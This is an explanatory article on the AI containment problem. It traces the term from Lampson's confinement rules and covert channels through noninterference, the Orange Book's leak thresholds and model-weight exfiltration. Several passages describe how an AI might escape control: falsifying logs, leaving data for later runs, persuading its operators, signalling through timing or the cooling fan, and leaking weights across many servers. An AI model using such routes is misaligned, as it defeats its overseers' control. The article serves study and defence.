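# The containment problem in AI safety: what the term means and how it is used

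## What the word containment is asked to cover

Containment, in AI safety, means restricting what an AI system can reach or affect, so that people can run it and study it without exposing everything else to it. The idea is older than the field. In the early 1970s, computer scientists were already working out how to run untrusted programs safely, and philosophers and AI researchers later adopted much of their vocabulary. "The containment problem" is a common name for the difficulty of doing this, but people use it to mean different things. Some worry about data leaking out of a program, others about a machine that wins over its operator, and a few about a technology spreading faster than governments can respond.

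By 2026 the phrase was in the news, after OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR examined the hack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Sabin (2026) covered the aftermath for the news site Axios in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, which has a second headline about AI's "agent containment problem". The article does not distinguish between the two terms.

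People disagree about whether an AI model is contained if it runs on a computer with no network connection and a researcher can use it. The researcher types questions at the keyboard and reads the answers on the screen, and nothing else goes in or out.

If containment means a perfect seal, an AI that answers a researcher's questions is not contained, because information leaves the machine with every answer and the researcher may act on it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues at length that people cannot fully control advanced AI, repeats the verdict that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". A machine whose output nobody ever sees is useless. Computer security started from a more permissive rule. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) forbade a program to pass information to any other program "except its caller", and here the researcher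 is the caller.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, also count an AI that can only answer questions as confined, though for a different reason. They list an AI with no connection to the world as another kind of confinement, and add that keeping an AI disconnected would still be confinement even when a connection would be safer.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) argue in *The AGI Containment Problem* that the system's answers are only part of the problem. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine about as able as a person at most cognitive tasks.) They point out that cutting the network does not protect the test data or the test hardware. Without sending anything out of the machine, a capable enough system might falsify its own logs or leave information on the disk for the next run, and the researcher would then be reading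 results that the system had arranged.

People who agree on every detail of a model's physical setup and use can still disagree about whether it is contained. Some of that disagreement is about what the model could do, but a good deal of it is about what "contained" means.

### The basic terms

An air gap, the absence of a network connection, is the simplest form of isolation. It is harder to maintain than it sounds, partly because, as Babcock and colleagues note, developers may make unintended connections to get around technical problems.

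An air gap limits what the computer can reach, but not what the model can reach inside the computer. Engineers use software for that. A sandbox is a software environment that limits which files, networks and other resources a program can use, typically by listing what the program is allowed and denying it everything else. A virtual machine is an operating system that runs inside another, with help from processor features, so that a program inside it has only limited control of the real hardware. The sealed computer might have all of these or only the air gap. With only the air gap, a model that can run code may be able to read and change anything on the disk.

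The model described so far only produces text for a person to read. It becomes an AI agent when software called an agentic framework connects it to tools that turn its outputs into actions on computer systems. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) covers failures an agent can cause through that software, such as sending data over a network without permission, deleting files, or making an irreversible payment. An agent can do these things without a person's help, whereas much of the older writing on containment is about a machine that can only talk, like the one in the sealed computer, and can affect the outside world only through a person.

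Much of that writing also assumes a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an AI "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Barrett and Baum use a slightly stricter one, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. No such system existed when they wrote, and their arguments concern what one could do. The assumption matters because a barrier that holds a modest program may be worthless against one that can find flaws no human has found.

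Alignment is the effort to make an AI's own goals and behaviour what its developers or users intend. Containment is for cases where nobody can be sure that effort has succeeded. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy write in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) that a system that had learned human values and helped its makers correct its faults "would not need to be contained". They regard containment as a tool for testing and development until such systems exist. Moon and Varshney want something more lasting. Their guarantee is meant to hold whatever the model's goals are, and they compare their method to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control is lost.

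### Four questions for a definition

A definition of containment has to specify what the barrier keeps in, where it runs, who may allow something across it, and what counts as a failure. Many of the differences between authors result from different choices on these points, which they often make without saying so.

Traditionally, the barrier is meant to keep information in, but it can also be meant to keep actions in. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) uses "confinement" for placing an AI in a restricted environment so that its actions stay there and "do not directly affect the external world". This definition rules out only direct effects, so the model in the sealed computer would seem to meet it, since its answers affect the world only through the researcher.

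Alfonseca and colleagues consider a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. A machine with an internet connection could in principle meet that condition, while a sealed computer could fail it if nothing stopped it from displaying a workable recipe for a poison.

Containment can also apply to a whole technology. Suleyman and Bhaskar (2023), in *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?*, an excerpt from their book *The Coming Wave*, define it as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down technologies at any stage of their development or deployment. Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, is concerned with proliferation. For containment in this sense, how well one laboratory seals its computer matters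 little if a hundred others can build the same model and leave it open.

Even for a single machine, it is not obvious where the barrier lies. Barrett and Baum count hardware as part of the AI system, including cameras, robot arms and monitors that display text, so the barrier lies between the researcher and the screen. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of work on AGI containment, puts it in much the same place, between the AI and the humans who deal with it. There the barrier controls what passes in both directions, so what the AI learns about those humans matters as well as what it tells them.

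Moon and Varshney place the boundary much further in, at the point where a model's output reaches the framework that turns it into an action. Their guarantee does not cover the sandbox, the operating system or the hardware, which all lie beneath that boundary. When barriers are nested, a program can also break through the inner ones and remain behind the outer ones. Babcock and colleagues mean this when they write of an AGI that "escapes part of its containment".

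Any useful system has to let something out, so a definition of containment also needs to cover who may allow it. Babcock and colleagues speak of preventing an AGI from tampering with its environment "without authorization". The developers decide whom the AGI may communicate with and through what media, and the container enforces those rules.

A definition of containment based on authorisation works well enough until the AI can influence the people who hold the authority. Suppose a researcher reads a very persuasive answer and plugs in a network cable. If the researcher was entitled to connect the machine, nobody has broken a rule, yet this is the outcome that people who write about boxing an AI fear most. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues also consider an employee who releases an AGI on purpose, for ideological reasons, and a non-expert who plugs something in without understanding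 what it will do. If whoever is at the keyboard can give authorisation, some of these cases are hard to classify as escapes, but if nobody in the room can give it, it is hard to explain how anyone is to use the machine.

The thresholds for failure differ widely. If containment means that no information reaches the wrong recipient, a leak of a few harmless words is a failure. Barrett and Baum treat containment as having failed when a superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. By that standard, containment might still hold after a model had copied itself from the sealed computer to a dozen others. For people mainly interested in testing, an altered log file is a failure even if the model never escapes. Moon and Varshney place truthfulness and deception outside the scope of their guarantee, so a model could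 lie to a researcher without breaching it, however much damage the lie did.

It is also unclear whether containment has failed when a model crosses the boundary but is caught in time. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* says that containment is meant to "prevent, detect, or otherwise control" what passes. On this wording, an alarm that goes off as the model reaches the network might count as successful containment, but someone who wanted the model never to reach the network would consider it a failure.

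### Boxing, confinement and containment

"Boxing", "confinement" and "containment" are ordinarily used interchangeably. Philosophers and forum writers favour "boxing", "confinement" comes from computer security, and "containment" appears everywhere. LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, files a post by SilentCal under the tag "AI Boxing (Containment)". *On Controllability of AI* uses all three ideas in one paragraph. It says that "containing" an AI in an isolated environment is "known as boxing", that researchers think confinement is impossible to maintain, and that powerful AI is therefore "uncontainable".

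The term has also changed within one author's work. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy set out to define the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem". Six years later, a paper he co-wrote credited his earlier work with defining the "Artificial Intelligence Containment Problem".

The later paper, the 2017 *Guidelines* by Babcock and colleagues, makes this practice explicit in a note on its first page, which says that AI boxing, AI containment and AI confinement "are assumed to mean the same thing". The convention does little harm within one paper, since the *Guidelines* soon specifies the goal as barriers that stop an AGI from falsifying tests, getting more resources, hiding dormant copies of itself in devices or hacking computers on the internet.

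It is less accurate as a description of what other people mean. The same paper presents Ray Kurzweil's remark that intelligence is inherently impossible to control, Eliezer Yudkowsky's role-playing experiment about talking a gatekeeper into opening the box, and Vernor Vinge's judgement that "confinement is intrinsically impractical" as examples of one opinion, that controlling AGI is impossible or infeasible. The three may well support each other, but a result about gullible gatekeepers is narrower than a claim about intelligence in general.

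Not everyone accepted this equation. A year earlier, Barrett and Baum had made confinement one part of containment. Their glossary defines confinement as measures built into the AI system, such as a metal box that shields its radio emissions. Containment includes those measures as well as any in the rest of the world that keep the AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Their examples include using other AIs to hold the dangerous one in check and enhancing human abilities so that people can keep up. Under this definition, a researcher's brain implant could count as containment, though few people would call it a box.

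In Bostrom's scheme, which Alfonseca and colleagues reproduce in a table, boxing is one of four ways to restrict what an AI can do. Boxing means "physical or informational containment" that limits the AI's sensors and actuators. The other three ways are incentives, inferior hardware or data, and tripwires that shut the AI down automatically.

It is safer to distinguish between confinement, boxing and containment. Confinement can refer to Lampson's problem of preventing leaks, and boxing to limits on an AI's physical and informational contact with the world. Containment is the disputed term, with at least six definitions in use.

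In the sense that descends from Lampson, containment means preventing a program from passing information to anyone not authorised to receive it. Many of the philosophers and forum writers who discuss boxing mean keeping an AI from influencing the people who run it, including by what it says to them. Babcock and colleagues, in 2016, mean a container in which researchers can test an AGI safely and get results they can trust, even when they do not know its goals or capabilities. Alfonseca and colleagues mean determining whether a program will harm humans and letting it run only if it will not. Moon and Varshney mean a mathematical proof that the software between an AI agent and the world allows only the effects that a stated policy permits, whichever available action the model chooses. Suleyman and Bhaskar mean the power to limit a technology, or shut it down, at any point from its development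 to its use.

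## Containment as stopping information leaks

The oldest of these definitions comes from a three-page note by Lampson about shared computers. In the early 1970s, many users shared one large machine and often ran other people's programs. Lampson, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, assumed that a system could already stop such a program from reading data it had no right to see. He was concerned with the data the program had to see to do its job.

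The problem involves three parties: a customer with confidential data, a service (the program that processes the data for the customer), and the service's owner, who supplied the program and must not learn what is in the data. Suppose a company calculates its taxes with another firm's program. The program needs to read every salary on the payroll, and the company wants to be sure that none of those figures reach the firm. The company may not be able to read the code, because the program may be a trade secret.

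Lampson saw two ways the service could still injure its customer, by doing the job badly or by leaking the customer's information. A customer who receives the wrong output has evidence of bad work and can ask for compensation, but a leak usually leaves no trace. Lampson set bad work aside because he knew of no general technical remedy for it short of certifying the program. Confinement deals only with leaks, so a program that gives its customer wrong answers can still be perfectly confined.

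### Seven leaks

Lampson gave examples of how data might get out, numbered from 0 to 6:

0. A service with a memory of its own can collect the data, wait until its owner calls it, and hand the data over.
1. It can write the data to a permanent file in its owner's directory.
2. It can create a temporary file, which services often need to do, and give its owner access. An owner who checks often enough can read the data before the service finishes and the file disappears.
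3. It can send a message to one of its owner's running programs.
4. It can hide information in the bill, because the owner has to get a copy. Restricting the form of the bill reduces this to a few bits or tens of bits. If the owner pays for the computing time, the amount of time used can also carry information.
5. It can signal with file locks, even if it may only read the files concerned.
6. It can vary how much it computes between reading and writing, or how often it moves data between memory and disk. Another program running at the same time can detect the effect on the system's performance.

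Leak 5 relies on a safety feature in many systems that prevents one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. If the service has a file open for reading, the owner's program will be unable to open the same file for writing. The service can therefore signal a 1 to the owner's program by keeping the file open and a 0 by keeping it closed.

To send a stream of bits, the service must also signal when a new bit is ready, and the owner's program must signal when it has read that bit. Lampson used three files for this, called data, sendclock and receiveclock. The table shows how a single bit, a 1, passes from the service to the owner's program.

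| Step | What happens | data | sendclock | receiveclock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither program has a file open | closed | closed | closed |
| 1 | The service opens data, because the bit is 1 | open | closed | closed |
| 2 | The service opens sendclock to announce the bit | open | open | closed |
| 3 | The owner's program finds that it cannot open sendclock, tries data, fails, and records a 1 | open | open | closed |
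| 4 | The owner's program opens receiveclock to confirm | open | open | open |
| 5 | The service finds that it cannot open receiveclock, and closes sendclock | open | closed | open |
| 6 | The owner's program finds sendclock free, and closes receiveclock | open | closed | closed |

Once the service finds receiveclock free again, it can send the next bit. To send a 0, it leaves the data file closed at step 1, so the owner's program succeeds in opening it at step 3. Neither program writes to any of the three files.

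Leak 6 is slower and noisier, since other programs affect the system's performance too. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code would still transmit the information reliably if the leaking program had any effect on performance, however small. He credited leaks 5 and 6 to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

He sorted the examples into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places the operating system maintains, where the service can write and an unconfined program can later read. They account for every leak except 4 and 6. The file locks belong here because the system keeps a record of which files are open, which the service can change. Legitimate channels are routes the service is supposed to use, such as the bill. Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all", and his example is the service's effect on the system's load. Later writers on operating systems usually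 count storage channels as covert too.

### Lampson's rules

Lampson first required a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. This deals with leak 0. Given that, one rule is enough to guarantee confinement:

*Total isolation.* A confined program makes no calls on any other program.

A "call" here is any transfer of control that the confined program causes. Lampson considered the rule "quite impractical" because it rules out so much. Leak 5 shows that even a harmless-looking request to the supervisor, the core of the operating system, can carry a message, so the rule would have to forbid all such requests. Leak 6 is worse because a program calls on the supervisor implicitly whenever it reads input, needs more memory or takes turns on the processor with other programs. A program could hardly run on a shared machine without doing any of these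 things.

His second rule is more lenient:

*Transitivity.* If a confined program calls another program that is not trusted, that program must be confined as well.

This works because confinement is imposed on a program when it runs, so the same program can be confined for one customer and unconfined for another. But the supervisor has to serve everybody and cannot itself be confined. The customer has to trust it, which for Lampson means believing that it will neither leak the data nor help a confined program leak it.

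To deserve that trust, the supervisor has to block every channel. Lampson thought storage fairly straightforward once someone had identified all of it. The supervisor can defeat the file locks, for example, by making a copy when somebody tries to write to a file that a confined program is reading. The confined program carries on with the copy, and the writer never finds out that anyone was reading. For legitimate and covert channels he added two more rules:

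*Masking.* The caller must be able to determine everything that the confined program puts into legitimate and covert channels.

*Enforcement.* The supervisor must make sure that what the program puts into covert channels matches what the caller specified.

Masking means that the customer writes the bill, so the service can't hide information in it. The service publishes its rates, the customer works out the sum, and the service can refuse the job if it doesn't like the price. Lampson admitted that this seems absurd at first, but companies already bought goods this way, by sending a purchase order that the seller could accept or reject. Enforcement may involve slowing the program down or making the disk do pointless work, so that the load on the system follows the customer's specification regardless of the data.

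These measures can take a lot of resources. If the customer is willing to accept some leakage, Lampson offered a less demanding alternative: limit the capacity of the covert channels and leave them open. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) explains that the total leak is then at most the channel's capacity per message multiplied by the number of messages. If a monthly bill can take only eight values, it carries at most three bits, so the owner learns at most 36 bits about the payroll in a year, which the company might reasonably accept.

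Lampson was more hopeful about confinement than some later accounts suggest. He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complicated system, but he said that the number of channels was "certainly not infinite" and argued that a trustworthy supervisor was possible. His argument assumes that his own examples are a sufficient list of channels, since he was only trying to show that the idea was plausible. Schroeder de Witt describes him more pessimistically, as suspecting that a guarantee of confinement may be routinely impossible in such systems.

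### What Lipner thought an operating system could prove

Lipner's *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975) described the problem as preventing a borrowed program from stealing, for its author, the information it processes for the borrower. Lipner wanted to know how far one could prove that an operating system prevents such theft.

Lipner's approach starts from a formally stated security policy. For example, the policy might let a program that has read secret data write only to files that are at least as secret. One then proves that the operating system never lets a borrowed program write to storage in violation of the policy, so nobody has to examine the program or guess what its author intended. Lipner counted a program's own stored variables, files, messages and file locks as storage, so such a proof could cover most of the leaks on Lampson's list.

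A proof about storage does not cover a program that varies its use of the machine to send a signal. Lipner traced this kind of channel to the perception of time, since the signal gets through only if the program's author can tell when things happen or how long they take. He suggested a scheme for closing such channels but did not think it practical. *Confinement*, a set of university lecture slides by Hook (2007), quotes his view that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little overhead, while closing the covert channel brings an "unreasonable performance penalty".

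The division has lasted. According to *Time Protection* (2018), storage channels can in principle be eliminated completely, and a 2013 proof showed that this had been done for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) notes that the proof does not cover timing channels. Lipner thought in 1975 that only part of what Lampson had asked for was provable, and proving that part for a real kernel took nearly forty years.

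### Yampolskiy's version for AI

Yampolskiy applied the confinement problem to AI in *Leakproofing the singularity* (*Journal of Consciousness Studies*, 2012). He defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation from the "confinement authority". An AI that breaks these terms has "escaped".

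"Escaped" is a technical term here, broader than the ordinary word in some ways and narrower in others. An AI that sends one unauthorised message has escaped, even if its program never leaves the machine, but one that the confinement authority decides to connect to the internet has not, whatever it does next. Lampson wrote mostly of data escaping, although he also wrote that a misbehaving program might be "trapped as a result of an attempt to escape".

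The confinement authority is new as well. In Lampson's problem, the customer decides what the service may see and how much leakage is tolerable, and also receives the results. Yampolskiy's definition allows one person to make these decisions and another to receive the results. In a laboratory, the authority might be a committee, and the researcher using the AI might have no power to authorise anything. Under a literal reading of the definition, the AI has escaped if it persuades the researcher to connect it, but not if it persuades the committee.

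Yampolskiy did not expect confinement to last. In his abstract, he says the paper tries to formalise the "leakproofing" that the philosopher David Chalmers proposed, and offers a protocol that "might delay" harm from a superintelligence while people benefit from it.

Ten years later, Yampolskiy presented the same material under another name in a 2022 essay, *The AI containment problem*. He again hopes to give researchers "a little more time" and again traces the problem to Lampson. Despite the essay's title, its first heading is "The Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem". An introduction above the essay, presumably by an editor because it refers to Yampolskiy in the third person, describes the subject as keeping AI contained "and only doing the things we want it to". The second half of that description is closer to alignment than to anything in Lampson's note, so the page covers three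 different problems under one term.

The essay also simplifies Lampson's rules, presenting them as his "Laws of Confinement" with total isolation first. It does not say that Lampson thought total isolation impractical and introduced transitivity to improve on it. A totally isolated program makes no calls, so the transitivity rule never applies to it. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* goes further and calls the four rules together the minimum requirements for effective confinement. If that were so, every confined program would have to be totally isolated, which is the conclusion Lampson was trying to avoid.

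### How the two problems differ

The most important change from Lampson to Yampolskiy is in what needs protecting. In Lampson's problem the only harm is the leak of a customer's secret, whereas Yampolskiy is concerned with harm to the world outside the machine. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012), a companion paper, describes a popular proposal to seal a superintelligence inside its own hardware so that it cannot hurt anyone. It traces such ideas to visionaries such as Eric Drexler, who had suggested confining very advanced machines so that people could study their output and use it safely. The 2022 essay instead credits Lampson and says that the confinement problem does not have its roots in "the singularity movement". Both accounts seem right, because the vocabulary and rules come from Lampson and the purpose comes from people like Drexler.

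The adversary in Lampson's problem is the owner of the service, who wants the data and may have written the service to get it, while the service has no aims of its own. In Yampolskiy's problem the adversary is the program itself, and it may have no accomplice outside. This matters because a covert channel needs a receiver. *Time Protection* says that a covert channel, in the narrow sense, requires the sender and the receiver to collude. Lampson's owner can read the signal because they know which files to test and when. Yampolskiy's example of a covert channel is an AI that sends Morse code by controlling the processor's cooling fan, but this achieves nothing unless a person or another machine is listening and can understand it.

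Lampson and Yampolskiy also disagree about which direction of information flow to restrict. Lampson worried only about information going out. The service has to take in the customer's data to be useful, and he regarded the problem of limiting what else it could read as solved. Yampolskiy's definition forbids unauthorised *exchange*, which includes information going in. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* explains, under the heading "information in-leaking", that an AI that learns about the outside world may find weaknesses there to exploit.

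Finally, the legitimate channel now leads to different people. Lampson's example is the bill, which goes to the owner, who must not learn the secret. Confinement does not restrict the results, which go to the customer. Yampolskiy's example is a text terminal through which the AI talks to its users. These users are part of the world that needs protecting, so the AI's answers are a possible means of attack.

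Some later work mixes the two problems. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cites both men and defines a contained machine as one that never leaks "classified information", either in its output or in how it computes that output. The definition follows Lampson's in form, but classified information now means anything that would harm humanity if other agents, including superintelligent ones, had free access to it. The condition on how the machine computes excludes even a machine that writes a dangerous string in its memory, erases it, and then gives a harmless answer, because somebody watching the memory could have read the string.

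This definition leaves out something that worried Yampolskiy. The paper says that a contained machine might use only unclassified information to persuade a person to reprogram it. It bases its idea of classified information on Bostrom's "information hazards", which are risks from spreading *true* information, so a harmful lie does not seem to count as a leak.

### Which of Lampson's rules survive

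Lampson wanted to confine "an arbitrary program", which includes an AI. If a supervisor blocked every channel, it would not matter how clever the confined program was. But it is hard to list every channel. Lampson's examples covered the possibilities he had been able to think of, and a superintelligence might think of others.

The requirement that a program be memoryless still applies, and it matters more than it did. Babcock and colleagues worry that an AI might leave information on a disk for its next run. This is close to leak 0, except that the information goes to the AI's later self instead of the program's owner. But the rule makes an AI less useful if people want it to keep learning or to work on one project for weeks.

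In Lampson's version of total isolation, the customer still gets the results, because confinement always makes an exception for the caller. If the caller is among those at risk, total isolation has to block the results too, which makes the machine useless.

Transitivity applies well to software. If a confined AI runs a program it has written or starts a second AI, that program or AI must be confined too. The rule doesn't work for people, because nobody can confine a researcher who has read the AI's answer and left. The researcher must therefore be trusted, and that trust must now include confidence that the AI cannot change the researcher's mind. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* restates the rule with "unreliable" where Lampson wrote "not trusted". This changes the meaning, since a program can be entirely reliable and still serve an adversary.

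Masking is the hardest rule to apply to a superintelligence, because it depends on the customer being able to work out what the bill should say without asking the service. People will want answers from a superintelligence because they can't work them out themselves, and they would learn nothing if they determined everything that appeared on the terminal. The rule can still cover features such as how long an answer takes to arrive, how many words it has or how much power the machine draws. For the answer itself, the nearest substitute is to let the AI choose only from a short list of permitted replies, which is roughly what Yampolskiy's protocol does. Enforcement still works wherever masking does, since a supervisor can hold a reply back until a fixed time whether a person or a superintelligence wrote it.

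The easier option that remains is to accept a small leak. Schroeder de Witt argues that this is much less safe when both the service and its owner are AI agents that can reason about each other. Limiting the number of leaked bits limits the harm only if the sender does not use them to reveal the most damaging fact available. He says an ordinary program has no reason to leak a credit score rather than a random fragment of the record. But two strategic agents with enough common knowledge might both see which fact matters most without discussing it. The service could then use a single bit to tell its owner whether the customer is likely to default on a loan.

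The contrast with ordinary programs is overstated, because the service's owner in Lampson's account may have written the service and could have told it to send the credit score first. But an AI agent can examine data that no one anticipated and pick the damaging bit on the spot, without anyone deciding in advance what to leak. The company that accepted a leak of 36 bits a year about its payroll was assuming, perhaps without noticing, that those bits would be fairly unimportant.

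## Side channels and how much leakage containment allows

Lampson did not know how to find every channel in a system, or how small a leak had to be before a customer could ignore it. Computer security researchers worked on both questions over the next two decades, often with military computers in mind that held both secret and unclassified data. They also changed the meaning of "covert channel", and most of them stopped asking for a system with no leaks.

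### Storage, timing and the disk arm

Lampson classed the file-lock signal as a storage channel, not a covert one. Under the definition the computer scientist Richard Kemmerer gave in the early 1980s, it is covert. *The Confinement Problem* (Crowell, Ng and colleagues, 2013) explains that Kemmerer called a channel overt if it uses objects meant to hold data, such as files and buffers, and covert if it uses some other observable feature of the system, such as a lock or the flag that marks a device as busy. Covert channels then include both storage channels, where the receiver detects a changed value, and timing channels, where the receiver notices how long something takes.

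Kemmerer developed a systematic way to search for channels. The analyst lists every shared resource in a table against every operation the system offers, then looks for resources that one program can alter and another can detect. Crowell and colleagues note that this gives better assurance than earlier, ad hoc methods but no guarantee. Shmatikov reports in the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* that an analysis of Secure Xenix, a hardened version of Unix, found 140 variables that programs could both see and alter, of which 90 were shared and 25 could serve as covert channels.

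Wray (1991) argued in *An analysis of covert timing channels* that some channels have aspects of both types. A well-known example uses the moving arm of a hard disk. In Shmatikov's version, two virtual machines share a disk whose arm serves requests in its current direction of travel before turning round. The receiver reads something at position 150 and waits. The sender then reads at position 140 to send a 1, or at 160 to send a 0. The receiver then requests positions 139 and 161 together. If 139 comes back first, the bit was a 1.

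The disk arm's position holds the bit, so this looks like a storage channel. But the receiver has to infer the position from which reply arrives first, which looks more like a timing channel, even though the receiver needs no clock. Anyone who follows Lipner in proving that a system has no storage leaks and treating timing separately therefore has to specify whether the disk arm counts as storage or timing.

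### Covert channels and side channels

A covert channel has a sender who wants to get a message through. Crowell and colleagues give the example of Keyboard JitterBug, a keystroke logger that slightly varies the time at which each keystroke reaches the computer. Someone who watches the computer's network traffic can recover the logged text from these variations.

A side channel can leak information without anyone intending to send it. The cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an observer can work out secret information, such as a key, from how long a computer takes to perform certain cryptographic operations, even when the software is working correctly. Shmatikov's list of side channels includes a less technical example, pizza orders at the Pentagon, where staff who order food late at night can unintentionally reveal that something is happening.

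The same physical effect can serve as a covert channel, which a sender uses deliberately, or a side channel, which leaks information by accident. If engineers prove that even a sender using the best possible code could get no more than one bit per second through variations in response time, that limit also covers accidental leaks by the same route. Measuring the leakage from a program that isn't designed to send data reveals little about how much a program could send deliberately, so anyone containing an AI that might try to communicate needs a proven limit. An AI with no wish to communicate can still leak information through a side channel, so good intentions do not solve that problem.

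### Noninterference

Both kinds of leak violate noninterference, a condition that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined and named in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, says that one part of a system does not interfere with another if its actions cannot affect the outputs the other later sees. So what an outside observer sees must not depend on what a confined program does.

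To state this precisely, treat the system as a machine that changes state as it receives commands. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from all the programs and people using it. Let purge(*w*) be the same sequence with every command from the confined program deleted, and let view(*w*) be everything the observer sees when the system runs *w*. The confined program does not interfere with the observer if

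view(*w*) = view(purge(*w*)) for every possible *w*.

Lampson's file locks fail this test. If the confined program opens a file and the observer then tries to write to it, the system refuses. Without the first command, the observer's attempt succeeds. The observer sees different results in the two cases, and one such sequence is enough to show interference.

The definition of noninterference does not mention channels, so it covers those nobody has thought of as well as known ones. But a proof of noninterference applies to a model of the system, which may leave things out. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a lecture on the 1982 paper, distinguishes the model, which describes what the system does, from the policy, which defines what security requires. If the model has no clock, two runs that produce the same outputs at different speeds count as identical, so the real system can have a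 timing channel despite the proof.

Noninterference can also be too strict. Shmatikov points out that programs release confidential information as part of their normal work. A login program has to accept or reject a password, and even a rejection rules out one possible password. The usual remedy, declassification, lets confidential information out only through a particular computation, in this case comparing the password with what the user typed.

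The exception is much larger for an AI that answers questions. If the observer is the researcher reading the screen, strict noninterference would require the screen to show the same thing whatever the AI did. So the designers have to exempt the answers, and the definition then places no limit on what they contain.

### How slow a leak has to be

Noninterference is also hard to achieve. Lipner proposed closing timing channels by giving each process a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity. Crowell and colleagues explain that this is difficult because programs on almost every system share resources and slow one another down, and because users have some sense of real time anyway.

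The US Defense Department accepted a compromise in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of 1985, generally called the Orange Book because of its cover. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, explains that techniques for slowing a channel below a certain rate often slow the system for its legitimate users as well. It therefore treats slow channels as a smaller threat and suggests three thresholds:

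- Above 100 bits per second, a channel is "high" bandwidth, and a system holding data at several levels of secrecy should not contain it.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable "in most application environments".
- Above 1 bit every 10 seconds, the system should, wherever possible, be able to keep a record of the channel's use.

The first figure was based on the hardware of the time, not on the size or value of any particular secret. Many computer terminals ran at about 100 bits per second, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device could display it.

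The thresholds are also less binding than later accounts suggest. Class B2, one of the Orange Book's higher security ratings, requires only a thorough search for storage channels and a measurement or estimate of how fast each could run, and it refers readers to the guideline. The next class up, B3, extends the search to timing channels. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) nonetheless states that a B2 system must avoid all storage channels faster than 1 bit per second.

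Proctor and Neumann's main complaint was that even a very slow leak can give away a secret. They imagined a channel so noisy that only a millionth of a bit of usable information gets through each second. A spy could still use it to learn the answer to a classified yes-or-no question in just under twelve days. They accepted low bandwidth as a defence in two situations. Some tactical secrets expire before they can leak, and some data has a price, so stealing it slowly might cost more than it is worth. They did not think anyone could put a price on national security secrets.

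They wanted designers to remove the channels altogether, and thought this feasible with a different kind of system. Each processor would handle data at only one level of secrecy. The levels would share disks and network equipment, but methods such as fixed allocations would keep one level's demand from affecting another's service. This would waste some capacity, which they considered a reasonable tradeoff.

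### A key and a terabyte of weights

The time a secret takes to leak is its size divided by the rate of the channel. A common size for an encryption key is 256 bits. The weights of an AI model, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, can take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At the Orange Book's three thresholds, a single channel would need these times:

| Rate | 256-bit key | One terabyte of weights |
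|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | about 2,500 years |
| 1 bit per second | about 4 minutes | about 250,000 years |
| 1 bit every 10 seconds | about 43 minutes | about 2.5 million years |

With the same leak, the machine contains the weights but not the key, which escapes in under an hour even at the slowest of the three rates. Keeping a key secret for a year would require a channel that carries less than about 0.7 bits a day.

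These times apply only if the thief needs every bit. Someone who has 200 bits of the key can find the other 56 by trying all the possibilities, given enough computing power. A thief might also compress the weights first and accept a slightly worse model.

The estimate of 2,500 years is also for a single channel. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who has compromised 10,000 servers, each of which leaks a ten-thousandth of the weights. At 100 bits per second per server, all the weights would leak in about three months. Limiting the leakage through each channel is therefore not enough unless total leakage is also limited.

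Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the size of the weights as a defence. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that in May 2025 the company announced limits on outbound traffic to stop anyone from stealing an entire set of weights. Anthropic expects the limits will eventually be low enough to make it very difficult for a thief to finish before someone notices, even if the thief has already broken into much of the system. It described the controls as preliminary. They would do little to protect a password or a customer's question, which is small enough to be sent out in an instant without any unusual traffic.

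An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used "containment measures" to mean protection against both the theft of a dangerous model and a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". A traffic limit addresses both risks if the escaping model has to copy its own weights out. It helps much less against a model that stays where it is and sends instructions to computers elsewhere, because instructions are short.

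### Leaks from language model services

The clearest recent example of a side channel in AI concerns users' data. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the contents of these pieces, but an internet provider or someone on the same wireless network can still see their size and timing. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested whether this was enough to reveal the topic of a user's question.

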